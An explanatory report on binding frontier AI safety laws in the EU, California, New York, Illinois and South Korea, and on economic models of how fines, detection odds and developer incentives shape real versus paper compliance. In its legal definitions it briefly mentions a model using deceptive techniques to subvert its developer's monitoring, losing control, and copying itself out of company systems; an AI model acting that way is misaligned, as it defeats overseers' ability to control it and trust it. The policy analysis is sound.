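# Mandatory Minimum Safety Requirements for Frontier AI and How Enforcement Shapes Compliance

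## What the law requires of frontier developers and what counts as compliance

Frontier AI regulation places safety duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Before 2025, these companies' safety work rested almost entirely on voluntary commitments, such as those that leading developers signed in Seoul in May 2024. Binding duties began in August 2025, when the European Union's AI Act started to apply to general-purpose models. California and South Korea followed in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The effect of such laws on developers' behavior depends partly on inspection and penalties, but first on what the laws require, because a court can hold a company only to the words of the statute.

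A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Lawmakers want a definition that a company can apply before it knows how capable its model will be, so most use the number of elementary arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's threshold is one-tenth as high, at 10²⁵, and it calls models above it "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

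A safety minimum is a safety requirement that developers are legally bound to meet. Post-release enforcement means the inspections, orders, penalties and lawsuits that follow once a model is in use or has affected people outside the company. None of the five laws requires a regulator to approve a model before release, as drug regulators do with medicines. New York's law comes closest in form, because it bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. The statement lists owners, addresses and contact persons, but does not address the model's safety.

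This report distinguishes compliance in substance, which means doing what reduces the risk behind a rule, from compliance with the letter, which means meeting the rule's stated test or producing its paperwork without reducing that risk. Suppose a hygiene rule requires restaurants to record the temperature of the fridge twice a day. One cook reads 11°C, logs it, throws out the chicken and calls a repairman. Another logs the same reading and serves the chicken. Both cooks obeyed the rule and recorded the temperature truthfully, but only the first made customers safer.

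### Three kinds of minimum

Some kinds of rules are easier than others to follow in letter but not in substance. A minimum requirement can set a result that the product must achieve, such as a limit on bacteria in a restaurant's food. For a frontier model, it might be a limit on how much the model helps someone trying to build a biological weapon, as measured by an agreed test. A developer whose model exceeds the limit is in breach, however hard it tried to comply.

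A minimum can instead require a procedure, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders test it, or protecting its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) in certain ways. A developer that follows the procedure has complied even if the model turns out to be dangerous. The temperature log requirement is a rule of this kind.

The law can instead require a developer to disclose what it is doing in a document or report. This approach relies on other people, such as customers, journalists and prosecutors, to react to what they read, rather than regulating the conduct directly.

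Real statutes mix these kinds of requirement, and SB 53 contains a hybrid that New York and Illinois have copied. A large developer must publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, and must then comply with it. The duty to publish is a disclosure requirement, but the duty to comply also obliges the company by law to follow whatever procedure it has written. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, accordingly describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding.

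### The main binding laws

The three American statutes share most of their wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the text of the state's RAISE Act before that act took effect. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) came third. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois statutes both adopt California's thresholds and its list of ten topics that a framework must address.

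South Korea's AI Basic Act is a much broader statute, and frontier safety is a small part of it. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the compute threshold, which the Ministry of Science and ICT set out in a legislative notice for the enforcement decree. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a system that meets the threshold is covered only if it also uses cutting-edge technology and poses a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights.

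The laws compare as follows in late 2026.

| Law | Developers covered | Kind of minimum | When it applies | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Providers of models on the EU market above 10²⁵ FLOPs, or that the Commission designates; no revenue threshold | Mostly procedure: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, cybersecurity. Some disclosure: incident reports | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
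| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOPs; most duties only for "large" ones, with revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the developer's own framework | January 1, 2026 | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California, plus registration | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
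| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | As California, plus registration and a yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency | As New York |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of systems of at least 10²⁶ FLOPs that also meet the technology and risk criteria; no revenue threshold | Procedure: risk management plan and user protection. Some disclosure: reports to the ministry | January 22, 2026; grace period of at least a year before fines | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,300) |

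Article 101 of the AI Act sets the EU's fine ceiling. The dates for California come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and those for South Korea come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government page for exporters.

Almost none of the requirements in the column on kinds of minimum specify a result that developers must achieve. The American laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition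 sets no limit on the probability of such harm. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it sets the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous and how it applies mitigations above them, but it lets the developer choose the thresholds.

California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident, or departs from its own framework. Setting the framework's thresholds too high does not incur the penalty. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still produce a short transparency report and incident reports, but the civil penalty does not apply to it.

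Incident reporting looks like the hardest-edged of the American duties, since it comes with a deadline: 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, with 24 hours in all three where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Much depends on the definition, though. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
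- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

So a developer whose weights are stolen need not report the theft under the first of these unless somebody gets hurt. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including the theft of weights.

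That Code, published in July 2025, provides most of the detail on the European side. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the Act itself contains only four broadly worded duties for these models (evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity). The Code is voluntary, but a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must bring in independent external evaluators for a new model unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. Evaluators need adequate access to the model before release, for which the Code recommends at least twenty business days. The American statutes set out procedure in far less detail.

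The Code also comes closest of the five regimes to requiring a specific result. Each signatory must define which attackers its security will protect the model from. The definition must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and a model that copies itself out of the company's systems counts as an insider. The Code therefore sets a minimum level of protection, but each signatory chooses the measures it uses to meet it.

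South Korea's minimum is the weakest in practice. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: missing transparency notices, a foreign company's failure to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A developer with no risk management plan therefore cannot be fined for lacking one until the ministry orders it to write one and it refuses. There may be no such developer to fine. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that when the law took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria.

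### Why legislators chose procedures and disclosure

Some early proposals were stricter. In 2023, according to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed that governments set up processes to write safety standards, require developers to register and report, and then secure compliance, possibly by licensing. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) considered how specific such standards should be. Specific rules are easy to check but go out of date quickly, and in a young field legislators may well pick the wrong ones. The paper recommended starting with broad principles under close supervision, urgently building the regulator's expertise, and moving towards detailed rules as knowledge improved.

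California's SB 1047 tried to go further in one step. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of at least $100 million, placed duties on computing clusters and auditors as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It also would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. That clause was a result minimum, though a vague one, so a court could have found a developer in violation even if it had completed all the required paperwork.

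Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That objection explains little of what followed, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold. His other complaint, that SB 1047 imposed stringent standards on large systems however people used them, fits the outcome better. After the veto he convened a working group, whose June 2025 report stressed transparency, and a California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" to carrying out the group's recommendations. New York made a similar retreat more quickly. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying a model that would create an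 unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the replacement text has no such prohibition.

One explanation for all this is that nobody had an agreed way to measure whether a model was safe enough, so nobody could write a threshold into a statute. CSIS gives a similar explanation for Europe, where legislators left the details to the Code because generative AI was so new. The other explanation is politics, which the history of outside audits supports. An audit is a procedure and needs no agreed measure of safety, yet California added third-party review to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage, and New York dropped it from RAISE after fierce opposition. Only Illinois kept it. A shortage of qualified auditors may have played some part, but ignorance about safe levels of risk cannot explain the removals. The requirements that survived were close to what the leading companies already did.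 The California Legislature found that major developers had made published frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. It added that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The states have adopted the broad principles of the 2024 proposal but mostly left out its close supervision. SB 53 directs the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and the Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year, but it doesn't require any agency to judge whether a framework is good enough. New York went a little further by creating an office, paid for by large developers, that can issue rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. The requirements for a framework could therefore go beyond the text that takes effect in January 2027.

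## How penalties and the chance of detection affect a developer's choice

Economists treat breaking a law as a choice based on costs and benefits. Becker (1968) gave this idea its modern form in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that a person commits an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and money. The cost of offending depends on the probability of conviction, *p*, and the size of the punishment, *f*. Suppose a street trader can make $1,000 by selling without a licence, with a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 fine. The fine costs him $500 on average, so he expects to come out $500 ahead and decides to sell.

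The expected penalty is the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability that the authorities find and punish the breach. Someone who cares only about average outcomes reacts in the same way to a 10% chance of a $5,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $50,000 fine, because the expected penalty is $500 in both cases. Inspectors cost money, while writing a larger fine into a statute costs almost nothing, so governments are tempted to inspect rarely and threaten heavy fines. But heavier sanctions can reduce the probability of punishment. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) adds that heavier sanctions may lead people to work harder at avoiding detection.

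A company that breaches a safety requirement gains mostly by not spending money on safety work. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to haul it to a waste site. The firm pollutes whenever hauling would cost more than the expected fine.

### A developer's three options

The polluter can only haul the waste or dump it. A frontier developer has a third option, because it can produce the required paperwork without doing the safety work behind it. Its choices are:

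- comply in substance, at cost *k*, which covers serious testing, security, outside evaluators and any delay to the release;
- comply with the letter, at a lower cost *c*, which covers writing the documents and filing them on time;
- break the rule openly, for instance by publishing no safety framework at all, which costs nothing up front.

Let *F* be the fine and *L* the other losses that come with punishment, such as legal fees and departing customers. Let *q* be the probability that someone discovers that the company complied only with the letter and that a regulator then punishes it. Compliance with the letter costs *c* + *q*(*F* + *L*) on average. Compliance in substance costs *k*, so it is cheaper only when

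*k* − *c* < *q*(*F* + *L*).

The left side is what the company saves by skipping the real work, and the right side is what it expects to lose as a result.

Several things have to happen before a company pays a penalty, so *q* can be small even when discovery is fairly likely. If there is a 40% chance that somebody notices, a 50% chance that the regulator then brings a case, and a 50% chance that it wins, *q* is 10%. The regulator also needs legal grounds to punish the company. The cook who logged the warm fridge and served the chicken anyway had broken no rule, so his *q* was zero no matter how many inspectors visited.

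Open breach is much easier to detect, since anyone can see that a document is missing. If the regulator always punishes it, open breach costs *F* + *L*. If the regulator also checks only documents, *q* is zero, so compliance with the letter costs *c* whatever the fine. Raising *F* then moves companies from open breach to compliance with the letter as soon as *F* + *L* exceeds *c*. Further increases change nothing, because a company that complies with the letter never pays the fine.

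### A worked example

The illustrative figures below assume that compliance in substance costs $55 million and compliance with the letter costs $5 million, so *k* − *c* is $50 million. They also assume no other losses and a worldwide company turnover of $40 billion. The lowest fine, $1 million, is California's maximum for one violation. The next, $90 million, is what PYMNTS, a news site covering payments and technology, calculates for a repeat violation lasting 30 days under a New York bill. The highest, $1.2 billion, is the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover.

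| Fine | Open breach | Letter, documents checked only (*q* = 0) | Letter, *q* = 10% | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $5 million | $5.1 million | $55 million |
| $90 million | $90 million | $5 million | $14 million | $55 million |
| $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $5 million | $125 million | $55 million |

With a $1 million fine, the company's cheapest option is to publish nothing and pay the fine. With a $90 million fine, it writes the documents, but a 10% chance of punishment is far too low to make it do the safety work. The safety work becomes the cheapest option only in the bottom row, and only if the regulator checks more than the documents.

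Dividing $50 million by the fine gives the value of *q* above which complying in substance is cheaper than complying only with the letter. A $1 million fine is too small even if punishment is certain. The developer would have to commit more than fifty separate violations, each certain to bring the maximum fine, before the fines outweighed the saving. With a $90 million fine, *q* must exceed about 56%, and with a $1.2 billion fine, about 4%. The $1.2 billion figure assumes that the Commission imposes the EU maximum. If it imposed a tenth of that, $120 million, *q* would have to exceed about 42%.

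These results depend on an invented cost. If real safety work cost only $5 million more than paperwork, the $90 million fine would be enough once *q* passed about 6%, though the $1 million fine would still be too small. The top row also doesn't describe how large developers behave, since the major ones were publishing frameworks before any fine existed. Either the documents cost them very little to write or they had reasons other than a fine to publish them.

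*L* covers some of the other losses that might deter a company, such as lost contracts and legal fees. Suppose these total $500 million. The $1 million fine then deters violations when *q* is above 10%, and the $90 million fine does so when *q* is above 8.5%. The second fine is 90 times as large but has nearly the same effect, because most of the company's loss comes from *L*. If *L* is large, legislators can achieve more by making violations public than by debating the size of the fine.

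Delay, by contrast, strengthens the incentive to skip safety work. Suppose the work holds a release back by 30 days and each day costs $5 million in lost profit, a modest assumption for a company that takes in about $110 million a day. Skipping the work then saves $200 million instead of $50 million.

| Value of *q* above which substance is cheaper | $1 million fine | $90 million fine | $1.2 billion fine |
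|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | never | 56% | 4% |
| Other losses of $500 million | 10% | 8.5% | 3% |
| 30-day delay | never | never | 17% |
| Both | 40% | 34% | 12% |

In this example, a month's delay costs the developer three times as much as all the safety work. A requirement that fits within the normal release schedule is therefore far easier to enforce than one that delays the release.

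The comparison treats *q* as fixed, but a company can change it by skipping more or less of the work. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a company that is legally required to remove people's data from a trained AI model but loses some of the model's performance if it does so thoroughly. An auditor can only use statistical tests to check whether the data still influences the model, and the tests are more likely to detect that influence when the removal is less thorough. The company therefore chooses how fully to comply. Frontier developers probably do something similar, running some evaluations properly and doing less where an outsider is least likely to notice.

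### When a fine becomes a price

Becker's model implies that a fine, however small, can only reduce the behaviour it punishes. The best-known counterexample is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child collected late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, the researchers began fining parents at six randomly chosen centres 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They removed the fine at the start of week 17.

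Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8.0 late arrivals per centre per week. The average rose to 16.4 while the fine applied and to 18.7 in the four weeks after its removal. The four centres without a fine averaged 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3 over the same periods.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not specify what happened to latecomers, so a parent might have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling the child. Once the fine was introduced, parents could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The second is that the fine changed a norm. Parents had seen the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy.

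The information explanation applies more easily to AI companies. Before 2025, a developer that cut corners on safety faced an unknown political response, possibly including licensing. Under a statute with a $1 million maximum penalty, the developer can put a figure on part of that risk. That figure is also small, at 0.03% of monthly revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year, whereas the day-care fine was about 0.18% of an average Israeli monthly salary at the time.

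The experiment has limits as a guide to corporate regulation. The offence was trivial, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have kept parents punctual. Detection was certain, so parents had no way to comply with only the letter of the rule. The finding may also not generalise. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) revisited the day-care study with a survey. Respondents complied more when there were fines and returned to their earlier behaviour once the fines had gone, with little sign that fines displaced social motives. Survey answers are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents, so whether the finding generalises remains open. Either way, the arithmetic above shows that small fines fail for frontier AI.

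### Harms larger than a company can pay for

Leaving safety to lawsuits after an accident can fail when the person responsible cannot pay for all the harm, as Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that would create $100,000 of liability the same as one that would create $30,000, because he cannot pay more than he has. In Shavell's model, the best level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. Someone who cannot pay for the whole harm minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss of his own assets, so he takes too little care. He may also take up an activity he should have avoided. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

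Very large companies can be in the same position if the possible harm is large enough. For example, a developer worth $100 billion might have an AI model that could cause $1 trillion of damage, and a $300 million safeguard might lower the probability of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, which is well above its cost. But it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $100 million, so a company that considers only its own losses would not buy it.

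A statutory maximum penalty limits how much a company can lose, just as a shortage of assets does. California caps its civil penalty for a single violation at $1 million, so even a much richer company risks no more from that penalty than one with $1 million in total assets. Private lawsuits are separate from this penalty, but victims usually cannot sue until they have been harmed.

The judgment-proof problem, which weakens liability, strengthens the case for safety minimums. Under a rule that makes companies pay for any harm they cause, Polinsky and Shavell's formula sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of punishment. If the harm is $1 billion and the probability is 10%, the fine is $10 billion, and for larger disasters it soon exceeds what any company owns. The expected fine for neglecting a required precaution only has to exceed the saving from neglecting it. If that saving,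 *k* − *c*, is $50 million and *q* is 10%, any fine over $500 million is enough, and a regulator can impose it before anyone has been hurt.

Shavell therefore lists direct safety regulation among the remedies, with two reservations. Regulation can only be as good as the regulator's ability to devise rules, and companies that follow the rules still don't pay for the remaining risk, so they may build more dangerous things than they should. He also assumes that a company must take the required steps before engaging in the activity. The frontier AI laws require no such approval, so regulation is a weaker remedy here than in his analysis.

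Compulsory insurance is another remedy, because a company that buys full cover pays for the whole expected harm through its premiums. In Shavell's model, this works perfectly if insurers can observe how careful the company is. If they can't, the company takes no care, since being careful doesn't lower its premium. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can shut out parties with few assets whose activity would have been worthwhile. An insurer of frontier AI would face the same problem as a regulator in telling whether a developer complies in substance or only with the letter of the rules.

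### Unclear standards and impatient competitors

So far, a company that complies in substance has had nothing to fear. In practice a regulator or court may punish it by mistake, especially when the duty is as broadly worded as "risk assessment and mitigation". Call the probability of this *s*. Compliance in substance now costs *k* + *s*(*F* + *L*), and the condition becomes

*k* − *c* < (*q* − *s*)(*F* + *L*).

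The strength of the deterrent depends on the gap between the two probabilities. If *q* is 10% and honest companies are never punished, a $1.2 billion fine creates an expected penalty of $120 million, well above the $50 million saving. If honest companies run a 6% risk of punishment, the gap shrinks to 4 percentage points and the deterrent to $48 million, so the company is better off with the letter. If the regulator cannot tell the two kinds of company apart at all, no fine is large enough to deter the company.

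Unclear standards give even a sincere developer reason to spend more on paperwork, because thorough records lower its risk of being punished by mistake. They can also lead to extra caution, since a company that is unsure what the rule requires will probably do more than it has to if each additional precaution visibly reduces the chance of a penalty. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the regulator can recognise good safety work. The detail in the EU's Code of Practice helps signatories here.

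Each company's choice depends on what it expects its competitors to do. The example assumed that a day's delay costs $5 million, but much of that loss presumably comes from customers who move to a rival's newer AI model. If delay costs only $1 million a day when every developer has to wait, a company saves $80 million by skipping the work if its rivals comply in substance and $200 million if they don't. To deter this with a $1.2 billion fine, *q* has to exceed about 7% in the first case and about 17% in the second.

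At a *q* of 10%, each company will do the real work if it expects its rivals to, and will meet only the letter of the requirements if it expects them to do only that. Both situations are stable. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that something like this may have happened in Haifa. Once several parents are late, one more adds almost nothing to the teacher's burden, so the fine may have shifted the centres from a habit of punctuality to a habit of lateness that outlasted the fine. Among developers, a visible case against one company could move the others towards doing the real work by changing what they expect of each other. A conspicuous failure to act could have the opposite effect.

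### Pressures other than fines

A regulator or court can often order a company to do the work it skipped. In the model by Lin and colleagues, a company caught by the auditor pays a fine and must then remove the data properly. Such an order alone adds little to the expected cost of complying only in letter. At a *q* of 10%, having to do $50 million of work later adds $5 million. An order to take the AI model off the market until the work is finished adds much more. If the AI model earns $30 million a day, a 30-day suspension costs $900 million. Even with a fine of only $1 million, complying in substance then becomes cheaper once *q* passes 5.5%, which is close to the 4% threshold under the EU's maximum fine.

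Damage to reputation also raises *L*, if the failure becomes public and the people who hear of it care. Customers will probably care a lot about a leak of their own data. They have less reason to leave over a neglected biological weapons evaluation, since most of the people at risk have no dealings with the company. Employees and investors may take the neglected evaluation more seriously, because a disaster could destroy the company.

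Personal liability addresses another weakness of corporate fines, that shareholders pay them while managers make the decisions. An executive whose bonus depends on an on-time release may accept a risk that is bad for the company. Shavell points out that the threat of prison can deter people who would be careless if they risked only their assets, though imprisonment places a heavy burden on society. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that prison makes sense only once fines have reached the most that an offender can pay. The New York bill takes a milder approach and would have a senior officer certify the company's filings. That gives the officer a strong reason to make sure the filings are accurate, but it does not strengthen a weak framework that the filings describe accurately.

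Finally, many people obey the law because it is the law. Becker accounted for this by including a person's willingness to commit an illegal act among the influences on the number of offences. In the three-option comparison, this unwillingness to break the law makes cheating less attractive to the company's staff whether or not anyone finds out. It is the only one of these pressures that still works when *q* is zero, so it is valuable where regulators do little more than read documents. But people who feel bound by the law generally feel bound only to do what it requires. A California developer complies with the statute if it publishes an undemanding framework and follows it, so its staff have no breach to feel guilty about.

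## How strict the minimum is and which companies it binds

Companies often share the work of making an AI product safe. One trains a general-purpose model, and another adapts it, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller dataset) to answer patients' questions for a clinic. Legislators have to decide which of them to bind and how strictly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a badly chosen minimum can leave the product less safe than no minimum.

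### A game between two developers

The argument uses a game with four steps. A regulator announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies agree how to split the revenue. The upstream developer, which makes the general-purpose model, brings it to safety level *x*. The downstream developer, which adapts the model, then raises the level to *y*. If either company withdraws, there is no product and both earn nothing.

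In the simplest version, the companies invest only in safety and customers pay in proportion to it, so revenue is *ry*. The upstream developer keeps a share δ of the revenue. Costs rise with the square of the work done, so twice as much safety work costs four times as much:

- upstream payoff = δ*ry* − *ax*²
- downstream payoff = (1 − δ)*ry* − *b*(*y* − *x*)²

The downstream developer moves last. Each extra unit of safety earns it (1 − δ)*r* and costs more than the unit before, so it adds (1 − δ)*r*/2*b* to the level it received. If the total is below *M*, the regulator's minimum for the finished product, the developer raises safety to *M*. If reaching *M* would mean a loss, it abandons the product.

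The upstream developer foresees this and compares two options. It can invest δ*r*/2*a*, as it would without regulation, if its own minimum, *m*, allows that. Or it can invest the least that meets *m* and keeps the downstream developer in business, which is the larger of *m* and *M* − √((1 − δ)*rM*/*b*). It chooses the more profitable option, or neither if both lose money.

### A worked example

Laufer and colleagues set *r*, *a* and *b* to 1. The table applies their formulas with an equal split of revenue.

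| Upstream minimum | Downstream minimum | Upstream invests | Downstream adds | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

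Without regulation, each developer adds 0.25 and the product ends at 0.50. Each collects 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 for its work, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

In the second row, the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49 and binds only the downstream developer. The upstream developer can now invest nothing, leaving the downstream developer to supply the whole 0.49 at a cost of 0.2401. The downstream developer does so because its half of the revenue is 0.2450, slightly more than the cost. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the upstream developer earns more than before, and the downstream developer loses almost all its profit.

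These figures assume the split stays equal, but in Laufer and colleagues' proof the companies renegotiate once they know the rule and choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The upstream developer's share then rises to 87.75% and it invests 0.245, while the downstream developer earns nothing. Final safety is 0.49 under either split.

The drop is tiny only because 0.49 is close to the unregulated level. With an equal split, any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers final safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the upstream developer earns more by investing as usual.

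### Why a weak minimum can lower safety

Without a minimum, an upstream developer that cuts its safety work by 0.1 lowers the finished product's safety by 0.1 and loses revenue, because the downstream developer adds the same amount of safety regardless of what the upstream developer does. A downstream minimum protects the upstream developer from that loss, since the downstream developer must make up the shortfall. If the minimum is just below the unregulated level, the upstream developer gives up a little revenue and saves much or all of its safety budget.

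The first theorem generalises this to every case in which both companies receive some of the revenue. In each case, some minimum below the unregulated safety level reduces final safety if it binds only the downstream developer. Not every minimum below that level does so, and the harmful range is wider when the upstream developer takes more of the revenue. In the example, the range shrinks to between 0.475 and 0.50 if the upstream developer takes only a tenth.

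The proof applies when costs rise with the square of the work. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies invest in both safety and performance. Safety again fell when the minimum was just below the safety level reached without regulation and applied mainly to the downstream developer.

Frontier AI laws mostly bind the upstream developer, so they avoid this mistake. The theorem applies better to regulating how people use AI instead of the underlying models. Governor Newsom leaned toward that approach when he vetoed SB 1047.

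### Why companies might ask for regulation

In the last row of the table, minimums on both developers double final safety and raise both payoffs from 0.1875 to 0.25. The developers could have done the same work without a law, but each pays the full cost of its own safety work and receives only half of the revenue from it. Without a law, each therefore stops at half the level that would maximise their joint profit.

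If the two developers promised each other to invest more, the downstream developer would have a reason to break its promise. Once the upstream developer had invested the promised 0.50, the downstream developer could add only its usual 0.25 and earn 0.3125, more than the 0.25 it would earn by keeping its promise. The upstream developer expects this, so it doesn't invest the extra amount. Regulation works as a commitment device because each company can rely on the law to make the other do its part.

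Laufer and colleagues state in their second theorem that this is possible for any revenue split that gives both companies a share. Both are better off when the minimums make each do slightly more than it would without regulation. A company already at its most profitable level loses almost nothing by doing a little more, and it gains more than that from its share of the revenue its partner's extra work brings in.

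This could explain why some companies call for regulation, as OpenAI did in 2023. But a large company may also favour rules that burden its smaller rivals more, a motive the game can't account for because it doesn't include rival companies.

Companies would support regulation only up to a point. In the example, joint profit is highest with minimums of 0.5 and 1.0. If the regulator raises both in proportion, payoffs fall to 0.1875, the same as without regulation, at minimums of 0.75 and 1.5. They reach zero at 1.0 and 2.0, beyond which there is no product. A regulator concerned about people who are not customers could reasonably want more safety than the companies would ask for.

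The companies may not need a regulator, since they could sign a contract with each other instead. A court that can measure safety well enough to enforce a legal minimum can presumably enforce a contract that uses the same measure, although Laufer and colleagues assume that the companies cannot bind each other. The case for regulation is stronger where an upstream developer has thousands of customers and cannot inspect them all, though a regulator would also struggle to inspect them.

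### Testing the game's assumptions

In the game, safety is a single number that everyone measures perfectly. Real safety tests have errors that companies can exploit. Suppose customers and the regulator see only the test score, and half the work to meet a minimum is cosmetic. Under the downstream minimum of 0.49, real safety would then be 0.245, about half the unregulated level. Under minimums of 0.5 and 1.0, it would be 0.50, no better than without regulation. Bad measurement makes a minimum that backfires do more harm, and it can eliminate the gain from commitment.

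The two companies often can't do each other's safety work, although a single number also implies that they can. A company that adapts a model for a clinic, for example, can't protect the original developer's copy of the weights or change what the model learned in its first training. If the downstream developer can't make up a shortfall, the upstream developer has less room to cut its own safety work, and a weak minimum is less likely to backfire.

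Penalties in the game are so heavy that no company breaks a rule. If the expected penalty were limited, the downstream developer might ignore the 0.49 minimum. If the upstream developer invested nothing, the downstream developer would earn 0.0049 by complying and 0.0625 by adding its usual 0.25, so it would comply only if the expected penalty exceeded 0.0576. A smaller penalty reduces the backfiring effect but doesn't remove it. If the expected penalty is 0.01, the upstream developer has to invest 0.14 to keep the downstream developer compliant, and final safety is still 0.49. But if the upstream developer overestimates the penalty and invests nothing, the downstream developer breaks the rule and final safety falls to 0.25.

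Commitment also depends on penalties. Under minimums of 0.5 for the upstream developer and 1.0 for the downstream developer, the downstream developer gains 0.0625 by stopping early. The upstream developer gains 0.164 by cutting its investment to 0.29, if its partner still has to bring the product to 1.0. The upstream developer's expected penalty must therefore be more than two and a half times the downstream developer's.

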